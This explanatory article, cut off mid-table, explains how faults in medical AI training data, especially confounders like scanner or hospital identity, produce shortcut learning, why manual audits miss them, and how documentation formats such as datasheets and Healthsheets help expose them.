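# Auditing the data behind medical AI: what manual checks miss and what automated checks add

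## What is a dataset audit, and what can be wrong with medical data?

A dataset audit is a systematic check of a dataset for faults that could mislead an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained or tested on it. Medical datasets are large collections of scans, photographs, heart tracings, clinical notes and patient records. The models are programs that learn a clinical task from this data, such as telling a malignant mole from a harmless one. They learn their medical rules, good or bad, from the examples rather than from a programmer. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) therefore expect data quality evaluation to play a key part when regulators approve medical AI products.

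Hospitals rarely collect these data with AI in mind. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, call the usual method passive collection: researchers gather data that routine care has already produced, which is quick and can yield records on hundreds of thousands of patients. *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* (2026) defines data quality as the degree to which data meet the requirements of their intended use, so whether something counts as a fault depends on that use. For example, a set of X-rays can be in perfect order for billing and still be poor data for training a model to recognize pneumonia.

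### Records, labels and attributes

A medical dataset has three parts, which *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) calls X, Y and A. X is the record, such as a photograph of a skin lesion. Y is the label, which the model learns to predict. A is the set of attributes, which are recorded facts about the patient or how the record was made. In ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions, Drenkow and colleagues used "malignant" and "benign" as the labels. The attributes included the patient's age and sex, the lesion's location on the body, the year of collection, and the image's height and width in pixels. A model in use normally receives only X, so any influence an attribute has on its answers comes through traces in the record.

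During training, the software repeatedly computes a prediction for each record, compares it with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the next prediction closer. Anything in the record that correlates with the label helps reduce the error, whether it is the ragged edge of a tumour or a hospital's stamp in the corner of the film. "We have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction," says Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University, one of Drenkow's co-authors, in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026).

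Developers hold some records back from training to check how well it went. They fit the model on the training set, choose between versions of it on a smaller tuning set, and measure the chosen version once on the test set. Many papers call the tuning set the validation set, but others use that term for the final test. *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook on US regulation, defines testing data as an independent set that developers never show to the algorithm during training. The test result is usually an accuracy, the share of right answers, or an AUC, the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

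### Five kinds of fault

Auditors have no agreed list of faults to look for. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026) reports that no established quality checklist exists for assessing public imaging datasets as training material, and it adapts its own seven categories of bias from tools designed for other purposes. But the same few faults recur across the literature.

The origin of the data may be unknown. A developer who downloads a folder of chest X-rays labeled only "pneumonia" or "normal" can't tell whether the pneumonia cases came from a children's ward and the normal ones from adult check-ups, how many doctors assigned the labels, or whether the patients agreed to this use. Provenance, the documented origin of data, would answer such questions, but it is often sparse. *VIDS* (2026) gave four well-known public imaging datasets an average of 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. That score needs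 some caution, because *VIDS* proposes a documentation standard and marks the datasets against its own rules, which call for machine-readable details on every annotation. One of the four, the lung-scan collection LIDC-IDRI, does describe how doctors annotated it, but in a separate publication that an auditor with only the files would not have.

Whole groups of patients may be missing or nearly missing from a dataset. If a test set has 950 adults and 50 children, a model that is right for 90% of the adults and 50% of the children is right for 880 of the 1,000 patients. Its developers can report 88% accuracy even though it does no better than chance on children. Representativeness is how well the people and conditions in a dataset match those found where the model is used. The gaps are not random. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) told a United Nations panel that the populations with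 the greatest needs are often the least visible in data systems.

Labels can be wrong. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) reports a board-certified radiologist's review of around 700 images from two public collections. In ChestXray14, a large set of chest X-rays, the share of images with a given label that showed the condition was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the documentation stated. The labels in MURA, a set of bone X-rays, were better, but they identified only 60% of abnormal cases involving degenerative joint disease. Wrong labels in the training set teach a model wrong answers, and wrong labels in the test set cause correct answers to be counted as errors.

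Medical datasets can also contain duplicates, which cause leakage, meaning that something in the training data gives away answers in the test. Hospitals often image the same person several times, so a developer who shuffles images rather than patients will put some people in both the training and test sets. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes how the model can then reduce its error by memorising features specific to a patient, which doesn't help with new patients. Splitting by patient is the standard remedy, but it relies on correct identifiers. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) shows 18 pairs of skin images that the metadata listed as different lesions but that manual review found to be the same one. Images are also widely reused across public 3D medical datasets, as *Dataset Collections* (2026)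 found using perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar short codes. A model trained on one of these datasets and tested on another may therefore be tested on scans it has already seen.

The fifth fault is a confounder, a factor associated with both the records and their labels in one dataset. It makes the two appear linked for a reason that may not hold in other datasets. Confounders are the hardest of the five to see because they can be present even when every record is genuine, correctly labelled and unique.

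### The two-scanner example

Suppose a hospital with two scanners collects 1,000 scans, 500 from diseased patients and 500 from healthy ones. Scanner A is near the emergency department and scanner B is in the outpatient clinic, so most of the sick patients are scanned on A.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Healthy | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

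Now suppose that one of the two machines produces slightly brighter images than the other. A radiologist would ignore the difference, but software can detect brightness far more easily than early disease. A model can then score well without using any medical information, by labeling every image from A "diseased" and every image from B "healthy". This rule is right for the 400 diseased patients on A and the 400 healthy patients on B, or 80% of the 1,000 patients, and its AUC is also 0.80. Here the scanner is the confounder, and the brightness is a shortcut, a feature that a model uses because it predicts the label in the dataset, even though it is not a reliable sign of the disease.

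In a hospital with one scanner and equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, every image would have the same brightness, so the model would give everyone the same answer and be right for half of them. Its accuracy would fall to 50% and its AUC to 0.5. In a hospital that sent its healthy patients to the type A machine in the same proportions, the rule would be right 20% of the time.

The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a case in which scanner identity perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin images from two clinics that had different cameras and very different cancer rates.

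A test set drawn from the same 1,000 scans cannot catch this. Suppose the developer sets aside 200 of them at random, splitting by patient, and keeps them out of training. Those 200 will contain about 80 diseased patients from A, 20 diseased from B, 20 healthy from A and 80 healthy from B. The scanner rule is right for about 160 of them, which is 80% again. That figure is correct for scans from this hospital with this arrangement of machines, but it doesn't measure how well the model recognises the disease. Although the test scans show different people from the training scans, they come from the same two scanners, which the model has learned to tell apart.

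Collecting more data in the same way does not help, since 100,000 scans with the same proportions would give the same 80%, only with more confidence. Cross-validation, in which developers rotate the held-back portion until every record has served as a test case, does not help either. Ong Ly and colleagues explain that what they call data acquisition bias is spread equally over the training and test portions, however the data are split. Their models averaged an AUC of 0.87 on test data from the original source and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. Some of that gap may come from ordinary differences between hospitals in patients and labelling, so it is better read as the total drop in performance from moving a model than as the effect of shortcuts alone.

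Data in which the machine is not linked to the disease exposes the scanner rule. External validation, which tests a finished model on data from places or times not used to build it, often supplies such data. One COVID-19 X-ray model in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) went from an AUC of 1.00 on sources seen in training to 0.38 on unseen ones. But a second hospital may also keep its type A machine near the emergency department, and then a model using the shortcut passes the external test too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) warns of this problem.

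### Auditing the data, auditing the model, governing the data

A dataset audit of the 1,000 scans doesn't require a model. A person or a program compares the labels with the scanners, which gives the table above, and someone then looks for the reason it is so lopsided. The reason may be harmless. For many cancers, a table of label against age would also be lopsided, but that link is real and will hold at the next hospital. Drenkow and colleagues accept that their automated method cannot determine whether an attribute is a reasonable feature or a flaw, and leave that decision to people with medical knowledge.

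A model audit examines a trained model's answers. In the example, comparing accuracy between scanners does not reveal the problem, because accuracy is 400 out of 500 on both. The auditor has to compute the AUC within each scanner, where it is 0.5, to see that the model cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones on the same machine.

Researchers disagree about which of the two audits deserves the effort. Drenkow and colleagues argue for starting with the data, partly because one audit covers a dataset and a task, whereas every new model needs its own audit. Ong Ly and colleagues think that measuring a dataset's bias without considering the model is insufficient, since a given architecture might be immune to one bias and vulnerable to another. These positions are compatible, because the table of counts is a reason to distrust any model trained on those scans, but auditors have to examine the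 particular model to find out how much harm was done.

The word "audit" has a looser meaning in medical AI than in other fields. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reserve it for an independent assessment, by people operationally separate from the team that built the system, to hold somebody to account. By that standard, a developer who counts scans per scanner before training is doing quality control. In medical AI, the term generally covers both kinds of work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) extends it to include a review of an organisation's data governance policies.

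Data governance is broader than an audit. It covers the rules, roles and records that determine how data are collected, described, checked, shared and used. *Exploring Literature on Data Governance in the Health Care of Older Persons* (2025) emphasizes decision rights and accountabilities, meaning who may decide and who answers for the decision. In the two-scanner hospital, governance determines whether the scanner's name stays attached to each scan, who must check the table, and whether that person can stop the release of the dataset. Without such rules, an audit may be impossible or may change nothing. But good governance in the usual sense doesn't guarantee good data. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026), a systematic review, found that data security overshadows data quality in current frameworks. A hospital could encrypt the 1,000 scans, restrict access to them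 and obtain every patient's consent, and still have the same lopsided table.

### The claim about audits

Some researchers make a stronger claim, that a data audit is a prerequisite for responsible medical AI and that manual audits are not enough. In *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, a study of walking patterns recorded by wearable sensors, Sadeghsalehi (2025) calls rigorous data auditing and governance a foundational step in responsible AI development, and describes manual auditing as resource-intensive and ill-equipped to uncover subtle or unexpected confounders. Drenkow and colleagues likewise see the best opportunity to deal with bias before anyone trains or evaluates a model. WHO's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards* (2026) also describes a "critical first step" towards AI in health, but that step is stronger national data governance and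 digital infrastructure, and the document does not mention dataset audits.

Calling the audit a "prerequisite" for a safe model seems too strong, because outside testing can also catch a bad model. In the two-scanner example, a trial at the one-scanner hospital would show 50% accuracy, enough to reject the model without anybody opening the dataset. But the developer would not learn why the model failed or how to repair it, and a trial at a hospital with the same habits would show nothing wrong. The case for the audit therefore has to rest on faults that outside testing misses, or finds only after the money is spent.

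Sadeghsalehi ran no manual audit for comparison. The model's odd behaviour first pointed to the suspected confounder in that study, a surplus of right-sided patients. The dataset's published description already contained the patient counts that confirmed the surplus, so a human reader could have started there. Drenkow and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers found some of the best-known shortcuts, such as watermarks on X-rays, by manual inspection. The argument against relying on people rests mainly on the size of the datasets and what the records contain. Checking one attribute in a table of 1,000 scans takes minutes, but the intensive-care dataset that Drenkow and colleagues audited has 34,386 patient records and 40 features, any of which might matter. And if a hospital never recorded which machine made each scan, nobody can make a table of scans by machine.

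## Why do manual audits miss subtle confounders?

People who audit a medical dataset by hand can look for faults by reading a sample of the records, studying summary tables, asking experts to relabel some of the records, and interviewing the people who collected the data.

Reviewing a sample by hand reveals faults in individual records, such as a blank image, a child's scan in an adult collection or a hospital's name in the corner of an image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and found on manual review that two of the collections mixed up frontal and side views. They sorted 892 images by hand, trained a small model on about two thirds of them, and used it to sort the rest of the collections. The model sorted 289 of 292 test images correctly.

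Summary tables show how many patients of each age, sex, diagnosis or hospital a dataset contains, but these totals don't reveal confounders. In the two-scanner example, the totals look fine, and the problem appears only when somebody counts the diagnoses separately for each scanner.

Relabelling records, as Oakden-Rayner's radiologist did, checks whether the original labels are right. It can't find a confounder, because a confounder can be present even when every label is correct.

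Interviews supply facts that never reached the files. A radiographer at the two-scanner hospital could explain that emergency patients go to scanner A. One question would also help with a real dataset, the gait data that Sadeghsalehi studied. Its published description gives the "laterality" of the stroke patients as 47 right, 2 left and 0 ambidextrous, and Sadeghsalehi takes this to mean the side of the body that the stroke affected. But "ambidextrous" describes handedness. If the collectors recorded which hand each patient prefers, 47 out of 49 is close to what any group of people would give, and the suspected confounder in the stroke patients may not exist. The hip patients' figures, 15 right and 0 left, don't have this ambiguity.

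### What the work costs

Sadeghsalehi calls manual auditing resource-intensive but gives no hours or staff numbers, so the time required can only be estimated roughly from the size of documented reviews. At an assumed 30 seconds per image, including writing down an answer, the roughly 700 images in Oakden-Rayner's review would take just under six hours. Reading all 112,120 images in ChestXray14 at the same pace would take 934 hours, or about 23 working weeks for one person. A second reader would double the reading time, and someone would also have to settle disagreements between the two.

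Auditors of medical images have a strong reason to check only a sample, because judging a chest X-ray takes a radiologist. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report a review of all 400,000 pages of a non-medical collection of scanned documents, a task that needs less expertise because most people can tell a letter from an invoice.

The four kinds of work take very different amounts of time. Tabulating labels by hospital takes minutes if the hospital is recorded, and an interview takes about an hour. Nearly all of the time goes to looking at records one at a time, which is also the work least suited to finding confounders.

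### Rare faults in small samples

Suppose that 0.5% of the records in a dataset have some fault, and an auditor reads a random sample of 400. Each record has a 99.5% chance of being sound, so the chance that the auditor sees no faulty records is 0.995^400, or about 13%.

That figure understates how often an auditor will miss the problem. The sample contains two faulty records on average, but about 27% of samples contain exactly one, which looks like an accident. Including the samples that contain none, the auditor sees at most one example about 41% of the time. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the fault whenever it appears. An auditor who notices it in only half of the faulty records will miss it completely in about 37% of samples.

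A larger sample helps and takes moderate extra work. The auditor needs 598 records to bring the chance of a complete miss below 5%, and 919 to bring it below 1%.

In a dataset of 100,000 records, 500 bad ones will hardly change a model if they are spread evenly, but they matter a great deal if they make up most of the diseased cases. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) describes a dataset with a similarly small share of diseased cases, which its researchers built to copy the training data of several COVID-19 models from that year. It combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients, from a public repository that had collected them from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from ChestXray14. The COVID-19 images were 0.36% of the total, so a random sample of 400 would contain one or two of them on average, and about 23%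 of such samples would contain none.

An auditor who knows about this sampling problem can largely solve it, with no extra work, by drawing a separate sample for each label. An auditor who compared 400 COVID-19 images with 400 others would have a fair chance of noticing that the COVID-19 images had arrows and annotations that the other collection lacked.

### A confounder that no single record contains

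Confounders are harder to find by hand because they are a property of the whole collection rather than of any one image. For example, a small marker might appear in the corner of 60% of the diseased X-rays and 40% of the healthy ones. Every image is genuine, so an auditor who checks them one at a time sees nothing wrong. The fault is the difference between the two percentages, and to find it somebody has to think of counting the markers in each group.

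Suppose the auditor does think to check for the marker and examines 30 diseased and 30 healthy images. If the sample matches the dataset's proportions exactly, 18 diseased and 12 healthy images have the marker. That difference isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. If the marker had nothing to do with the disease, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 12% of the time, and researchers normally require less than 5%. With 50 of each, the same percentages would just reach significance. But real samples vary, so an auditor needs nearly 100 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 of each, the chance is about one in three.

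A model trained on this dataset avoids this problem because it processes every image. If half the patients are diseased, a rule that labels all marked images as diseased is right for 60% of patients. That gain is modest, but the mark is far easier to detect than early disease.

Another difficulty is the number of comparisons an auditor has to make. Comparing each of the 40 attributes in the intensive-care dataset of Drenkow and colleagues with the label takes 40 tables, which is an afternoon's work. But two attributes can predict a label together when neither does alone. Suppose scanner A is used for sick patients in the morning and healthy patients in the afternoon, and scanner B for the reverse. A table by scanner would look balanced, and so would a table by time of day, but the two attributes together would reveal the diagnosis. To rule out such cases, the auditor has to examine every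 pair, and 40 attributes make 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), which would take 26 hours at two minutes per table.

The 780 tables also produce false alarms. If no pair had a real connection with the label, a 5% test would still flag about 39 of them. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.006%. At that threshold, the auditor needs about 200 diseased and 200 healthy cases, rather than 50 of each, before a gap of 60% to 40% counts as a finding. Testing more pairs raises the number of cases needed for each finding, so a person who reads a few hundred images can't search widely and still have enough evidence.

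Chest drains are the best-known example of a confounder that is easy to see but that auditors don't think to count. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around a lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Zech and colleagues note that drains frequently appear in the ChestXray14 images labelled as pneumothorax, so a model may learn to detect the obvious drain instead of the leak, which can be subtle. In an emergency department, the model might then clear untreated patients, who need help most. Radiologists recognise chest drains and expect to see them in patients with a pneumothorax, so no individual image looks wrong. Zech and colleagues add that such a shortcut can even generalise well to other hospitals, since doctors everywhere use the same treatment.

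However, a manual check can reveal a serious problem when the suspect attribute is recorded and someone makes the right table. Zech and colleagues' summary table gives these counts for two of their hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, the source of ChestXray14.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
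| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 | 1.2% |

The AUC of the rule "images from Mount Sinai are more likely to show pneumonia" can be calculated by hand. In a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, the chance that the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai is 0.915, and the chance that the other image comes from NIH is 0.799. Both are true for 73.1% of pairs, which the rule ranks correctly. In another 25.2%, both images come from the same place, so the rule can only guess and gets credit for half. The AUC is 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran the same rule on their test images and got 0.861. A pneumonia model trained on this mixture could therefore score above 0.85 without any knowledge of lungs, and this can be worked out without opening an X-ray.

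A model trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from both systems combined. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as models trained at just one of the two. Most of the apparent improvement from pooling therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When both had a rate of 5%, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana University's hospitals, the third system in the study. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. This is strong evidence that the difference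 in rates led the model to use the shortcut, because the researchers changed nothing else. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia.

The table of counts has limits as proof of a flaw, because an auditor can't use it alone to separate the causes of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%. Some of the gap was real, because most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines that staff bring to patients too unstable to travel. Some came from the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images, which counted a case as positive when a radiologist had merely raised the possibility.

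### Signals that people do not see

Zech and colleagues also trained a model to identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Part of the explanation is visible to anyone, because the hospitals use different metal tokens in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, they found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough by themselves to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Most of those regions contain no token, and the researchers suspect that the model also detects small differences in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

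A team at Dartmouth Health trained models on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer, ZME Science reports. The models were right 63% of the time for beans and 73% for beer, though beer has no plausible effect on the shape of a knee. They could also identify the clinical site with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's race with 92.1% and the patient's sex with 98.7%, as well as the manufacturer of the X-ray machine. The researchers think the models detected traits like these, which correlate with diet, and used them to predict it.

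Accuracy is a poor measure here. If 70% of the patients avoided beer, a model that always answered "avoids beer" would be right 70% of the time, and ZME Science doesn't give the actual share who avoided it. It does report that the results were statistically significant. For an auditor, the more worrying finding is that the cues remained after extensive processing to make the images uniform. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that when the team stopped a model from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

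*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful account of how such a signal works. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light, which lets doctors map blood and oxygen. The study used calf images from 295 people, 153 with peripheral artery disease and 142 healthy. The images came from two machines of the same commercial model.

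The machines were not identical. One had several broken sensors, which left streaks in the image, and a ring-shaped pattern of noise. In the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. Water-tank tests of these and two other machines also found differences in laser energy and sensor noise. Specialists can see some of these faults in the raw images, and the team wrote a five-step procedure to correct them. The correction cut the images' measured dependence on the machine from 0.440 to 0.189, where 0 means no dependence. Their dependence on the disease barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.043. So even after the correction, the images depended over four times as strongly on the machine as on the disease, by this measure.

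A model trained to identify the machine from the corrected images had an AUC of 1.0. When the researchers gradually reduced its input to a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, its AUC was still 0.98 with all six wavelengths of light, but fell to 0.74 with one.

Recognising the machine does no harm by itself. To find out when it becomes a shortcut, the team trained disease models on datasets in which they controlled how strongly the machine was correlated with the diagnosis. They measured this with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when either one determines the other. If half of the patients are ill and each of two machines images half of all patients, phi is the share of ill patients imaged on one machine minus the share of healthy patients imaged on it. For the two-scanner hospital, phi is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At a phi of 1 or −1, the models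 called everyone from one machine ill and everyone from the other healthy. Bias was already evident at 0.25, where 62.5% of the ill and 37.5% of the healthy come from the same machine. Those shares are very close to those of the imaginary marker, which appears on 60% of ill patients' images and 40% of healthy patients' images, and which an auditor with 30 cases of each kind will usually fail to confirm.

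Bender and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the difficulty of the two tasks. Their models detected the disease with an AUC of only about 0.77 but identified the machine perfectly, so even a weak link between the two was worth using. Models might tolerate a higher phi if the diagnosis were easier or the trace of the machine fainter. The team also notes that the two machines were different versions of the same model, so some of the contrast may come from the version. The experiment didn't test whether specialists could sort the corrected images by machine, so the claim that the remaining signal is invisible to people is only a reasonable inference.

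A manual auditor could have caught this confounder even though its signal was invisible in the images. The study's records included the machine used for every patient, so an auditor could have tabulated diagnosis by machine, seen a phi of 0.25 or 0.6, and flagged the problem without knowing anything about broken sensors. However, the experiment shows that images from two machines aren't necessarily safe to pool just because they look the same.

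### How researchers found the known cases

If people are bad at finding confounders, we should see that in how the famous ones were found. For each case, the table below lists what led researchers to the confounder and what a person could have checked in the data without training a model.

| Case | What led researchers to it | Check that needs no model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays from several hospital systems | Lower scores at other hospitals, then a model that could name the hospital | Pneumonia rate by hospital |
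| Emergency and ward X-rays at Mount Sinai | A model that separated the departments without error, then manual review | Pneumonia rate by department |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Lower scores on outside data, then tools that show what a model uses | Source of the images by label |
| Chest drains | Manual inspection, according to Drenkow and colleagues | Count of drains with and without the diagnosis |
| Knee X-rays and diet | Models trained on purpose to predict something absurd | Diet by clinical site |
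| Photoacoustic images | Researchers who suspected the machine from the start | Diagnosis by machine |
| Gait recordings | A model that ignored the left foot | Affected side in the published description |

In five of the seven, a trained model supplied the first evidence. The COVID-19 case is typical. The researchers trained models on the mixture of 408 and 112,120 images, then tested them on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, where the models lost half of their predictive performance. They first checked whether something other than a confounder could explain the drop. Simpler models had the same drop, so excessive complexity wasn't the cause. A difference in what counted as a positive case wasn't the cause either, because the drop remained when they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

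The researchers then examined the models with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the markers for left and right, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to turn an X-ray without COVID-19 into one that resembled the COVID-19 images, and the reverse. It altered the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but it also added and removed markers. Finally, they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. This raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplied the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times had much smaller effects.

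When the final version appeared in a journal, the team's department at the University of Washington, the Allen School (2021), announced that the models had ignored clinically significant indicators. The preprint makes the weaker claim that a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

Drenkow and colleagues credit manual inspection with the watermark discoveries, but it deserves only part of the credit for finding the COVID-19 markers. The researchers became suspicious because of test scores and used the models to find where to look. Their preprint also includes a check that involves no disease model. They averaged all the images from each collection, pixel by pixel, and the markers and borders differ visibly in the four resulting pictures. Anyone with the files could have done this before training began. Asking where the images came from would have revealed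 even sooner that every COVID-19 image came from one source and every other image from another.

The checks in the right-hand column are simple, but they look easy partly because we already know the answer. Someone auditing a new dataset doesn't know whether to tabulate the department, the marker, the machine or the side of the body. Zech and colleagues had this problem at Mount Sinai. Their model distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). They later learned that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. They write that these features "only became apparent to us after manual image review".

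That sentence supports both sides of the argument. The team had already sorted 490 Mount Sinai images into frontal and side views. If those images were a random sample, about 20 came from the emergency department, and apparently nobody remarked on them, because the readers were answering a different question. Once the model had led people to ask how the departments differed, they found the answer by looking at the images, so the obstacle had been knowing what to ask.

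These cases do not test Sadeghsalehi's claim against manual auditing, which the paper supports with a single reference, a 2021 review of machine learning for COVID-19 imaging. A proper test would need auditors to search a dataset by hand for a stated number of hours and declare it clean, and a model to then find a confounder in it. The cases show only that people who built and used datasets overlooked confounders while reading the data for other purposes. For most of the cases, the right-hand column suggests that a determined auditor would have found the confounder.

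There is also some evidence that careful human curation prevents confounders. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a search for two cues, sharpness and contrast, in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Both appeared in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither appeared in the three collections curated by medical professionals. Four collections are too few to show that the curators' expertise made the difference, and the search covered only two of the many cues a model might use.

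The more practical response is to divide the work between software and radiologists. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review from one year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable radiology models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. The paper's software computes statistics for a whole collection of images and suggests a subset for people to examine. Radiologists can then judge that subset instead of searching the whole collection, which suits them because they are good at explaining a difference once someone has pointed it out.

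Even an auditor who knows what to ask can miss some confounders. Bender and colleagues warn that a single machine changes over time, as sensors wear out and engineers update the software or replace parts. If a study scans its patients in the spring and its healthy volunteers in the autumn, those changes will correlate with the diagnosis. Every row lists the same machine, and the images may look alike to a specialist. A table of diagnosis by scan date would expose the problem, but only if the released dataset includes the dates.

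## Which data governance practices are recommended, and which are required by law?

Tabulating diagnoses by scanner or scan date is easy if the dataset's makers recorded and released that information. Most governance practices that researchers recommend for medical AI aim to make such information available. They specify what makers should document about a dataset, and some also specify what users should check. All are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator adopts them. Laws in the European Union (EU) and the United States address some of the same issues but let manufacturers choose most of their methods.

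A hospital can describe a dataset accurately without testing it. The two-scanner hospital, for example, could describe its data truthfully without anyone counting the diagnoses on each machine.

### Datasheets, Healthsheets and data cards

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version is a list of questions that a dataset's creators answer in prose. The questions follow the life of the dataset, from the reasons for making it to its collection, cleaning, distribution and upkeep. Here are some of them, paraphrased:

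- Is the dataset a sample from a larger set, and how did the creators verify that it represents that set?
- What equipment or procedures produced the data, and how did the creators validate them?
- Over what period did the collection take place?
- Which subgroups, such as age bands, does the dataset identify, and how large are they?
- Does it have known errors, noise or redundant records?

Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read all the datasheet questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. They also want creators to answer the questions manually, because a datasheet's main purpose for creators is to make them reflect on their choices. They do not intend a datasheet to verify what a dataset contains, so a reader gets only the creators' own account.

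The two-scanner dataset's creators could answer every question above honestly without exposing the fault, because none requires them to compare the labels from the two scanners.

Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) adapted the datasheet to medical data in *Healthsheet*, which does include that question. They interviewed 21 experts, seven of them clinicians, and tested the questionnaire on three public datasets. The interviewees worried most about missing background information, subjective labels, and unclear rules on which patients the data included. One remarked that a phrase such as "all the X-rays from this neonatal unit" is very informative to insiders but meaningless to most other people.

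A Healthsheet therefore covers how many people labelled each record, what guidelines they followed and how often they agreed. It also covers any previous audits of the dataset, who did them and what they found. Under confounding factors, it includes the question "were healthy patients recorded on one device and diseased patients on another?" To answer that properly, the two-scanner hospital would have to count the healthy and diseased patients recorded on each scanner, which would reveal the problem.

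As a worked example, the researchers filled in a Healthsheet for MIMIC-III, a public database of 46,520 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, using whatever documentation they could find. They answered "not applicable" to the question about devices because this version of the database has no labels. Other researchers add labels later, for tasks such as predicting how long a patient will stay. The database's original makers can't document a confounder for a label that doesn't exist yet, so whoever adds the labels has to answer the question again. They can start from the note in the MIMIC-III sheet that the hospital changed its electronic records system in 2008.

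Data cards are a shorter format that reviewers and other non-specialists can also read. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed them at Google while making 22 cards with 12 teams, and describe them in *Data Cards* (2022). Their template covers 31 themes, including funding, sources, labelling and any known correlations or skews in the data. They recommend asking about each theme at three levels of detail, which they call "telescope", "periscope" and "microscope". For sensitive attributes such as race, a telescope question is whether the dataset contains any. A periscope question is whether the team collected each one on purpose or whether someone could infer it from other data. A microscope question is why the dataset contains them and how that might affect its use.

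The same scheme would work for scanners. The telescope question would be whether the images come from more than one machine. The periscope question would be how many scans of each diagnosis each machine produced, and the answer would show the lopsided table. The microscope question would be why some patients went to one machine rather than the other, and the answer would explain the imbalance.

Pushkarna and colleagues found microscope questions the hardest to answer, because people have to put into words things they know but have never written down. They think software can often answer periscope questions, and more accurately than people can. This is largely compatible with the preference of Gebru and colleagues for manual work, because some answers depend on knowledge that only people have. For example, a program can count scans, but only someone at the hospital knows that emergency patients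 go to scanner A.

All three formats are voluntary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that organisations admit no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet. This rule would require someone to check that the datasheet exists, but not that its answers are correct.

### Provenance in published studies

A doctor or regulator who reads about a model usually sees the published study rather than the dataset's own documentation. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist of what a study should report if it develops or evaluates a model for predicting a diagnosis or a patient's future health.

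| Item | What the authors of a study should report |
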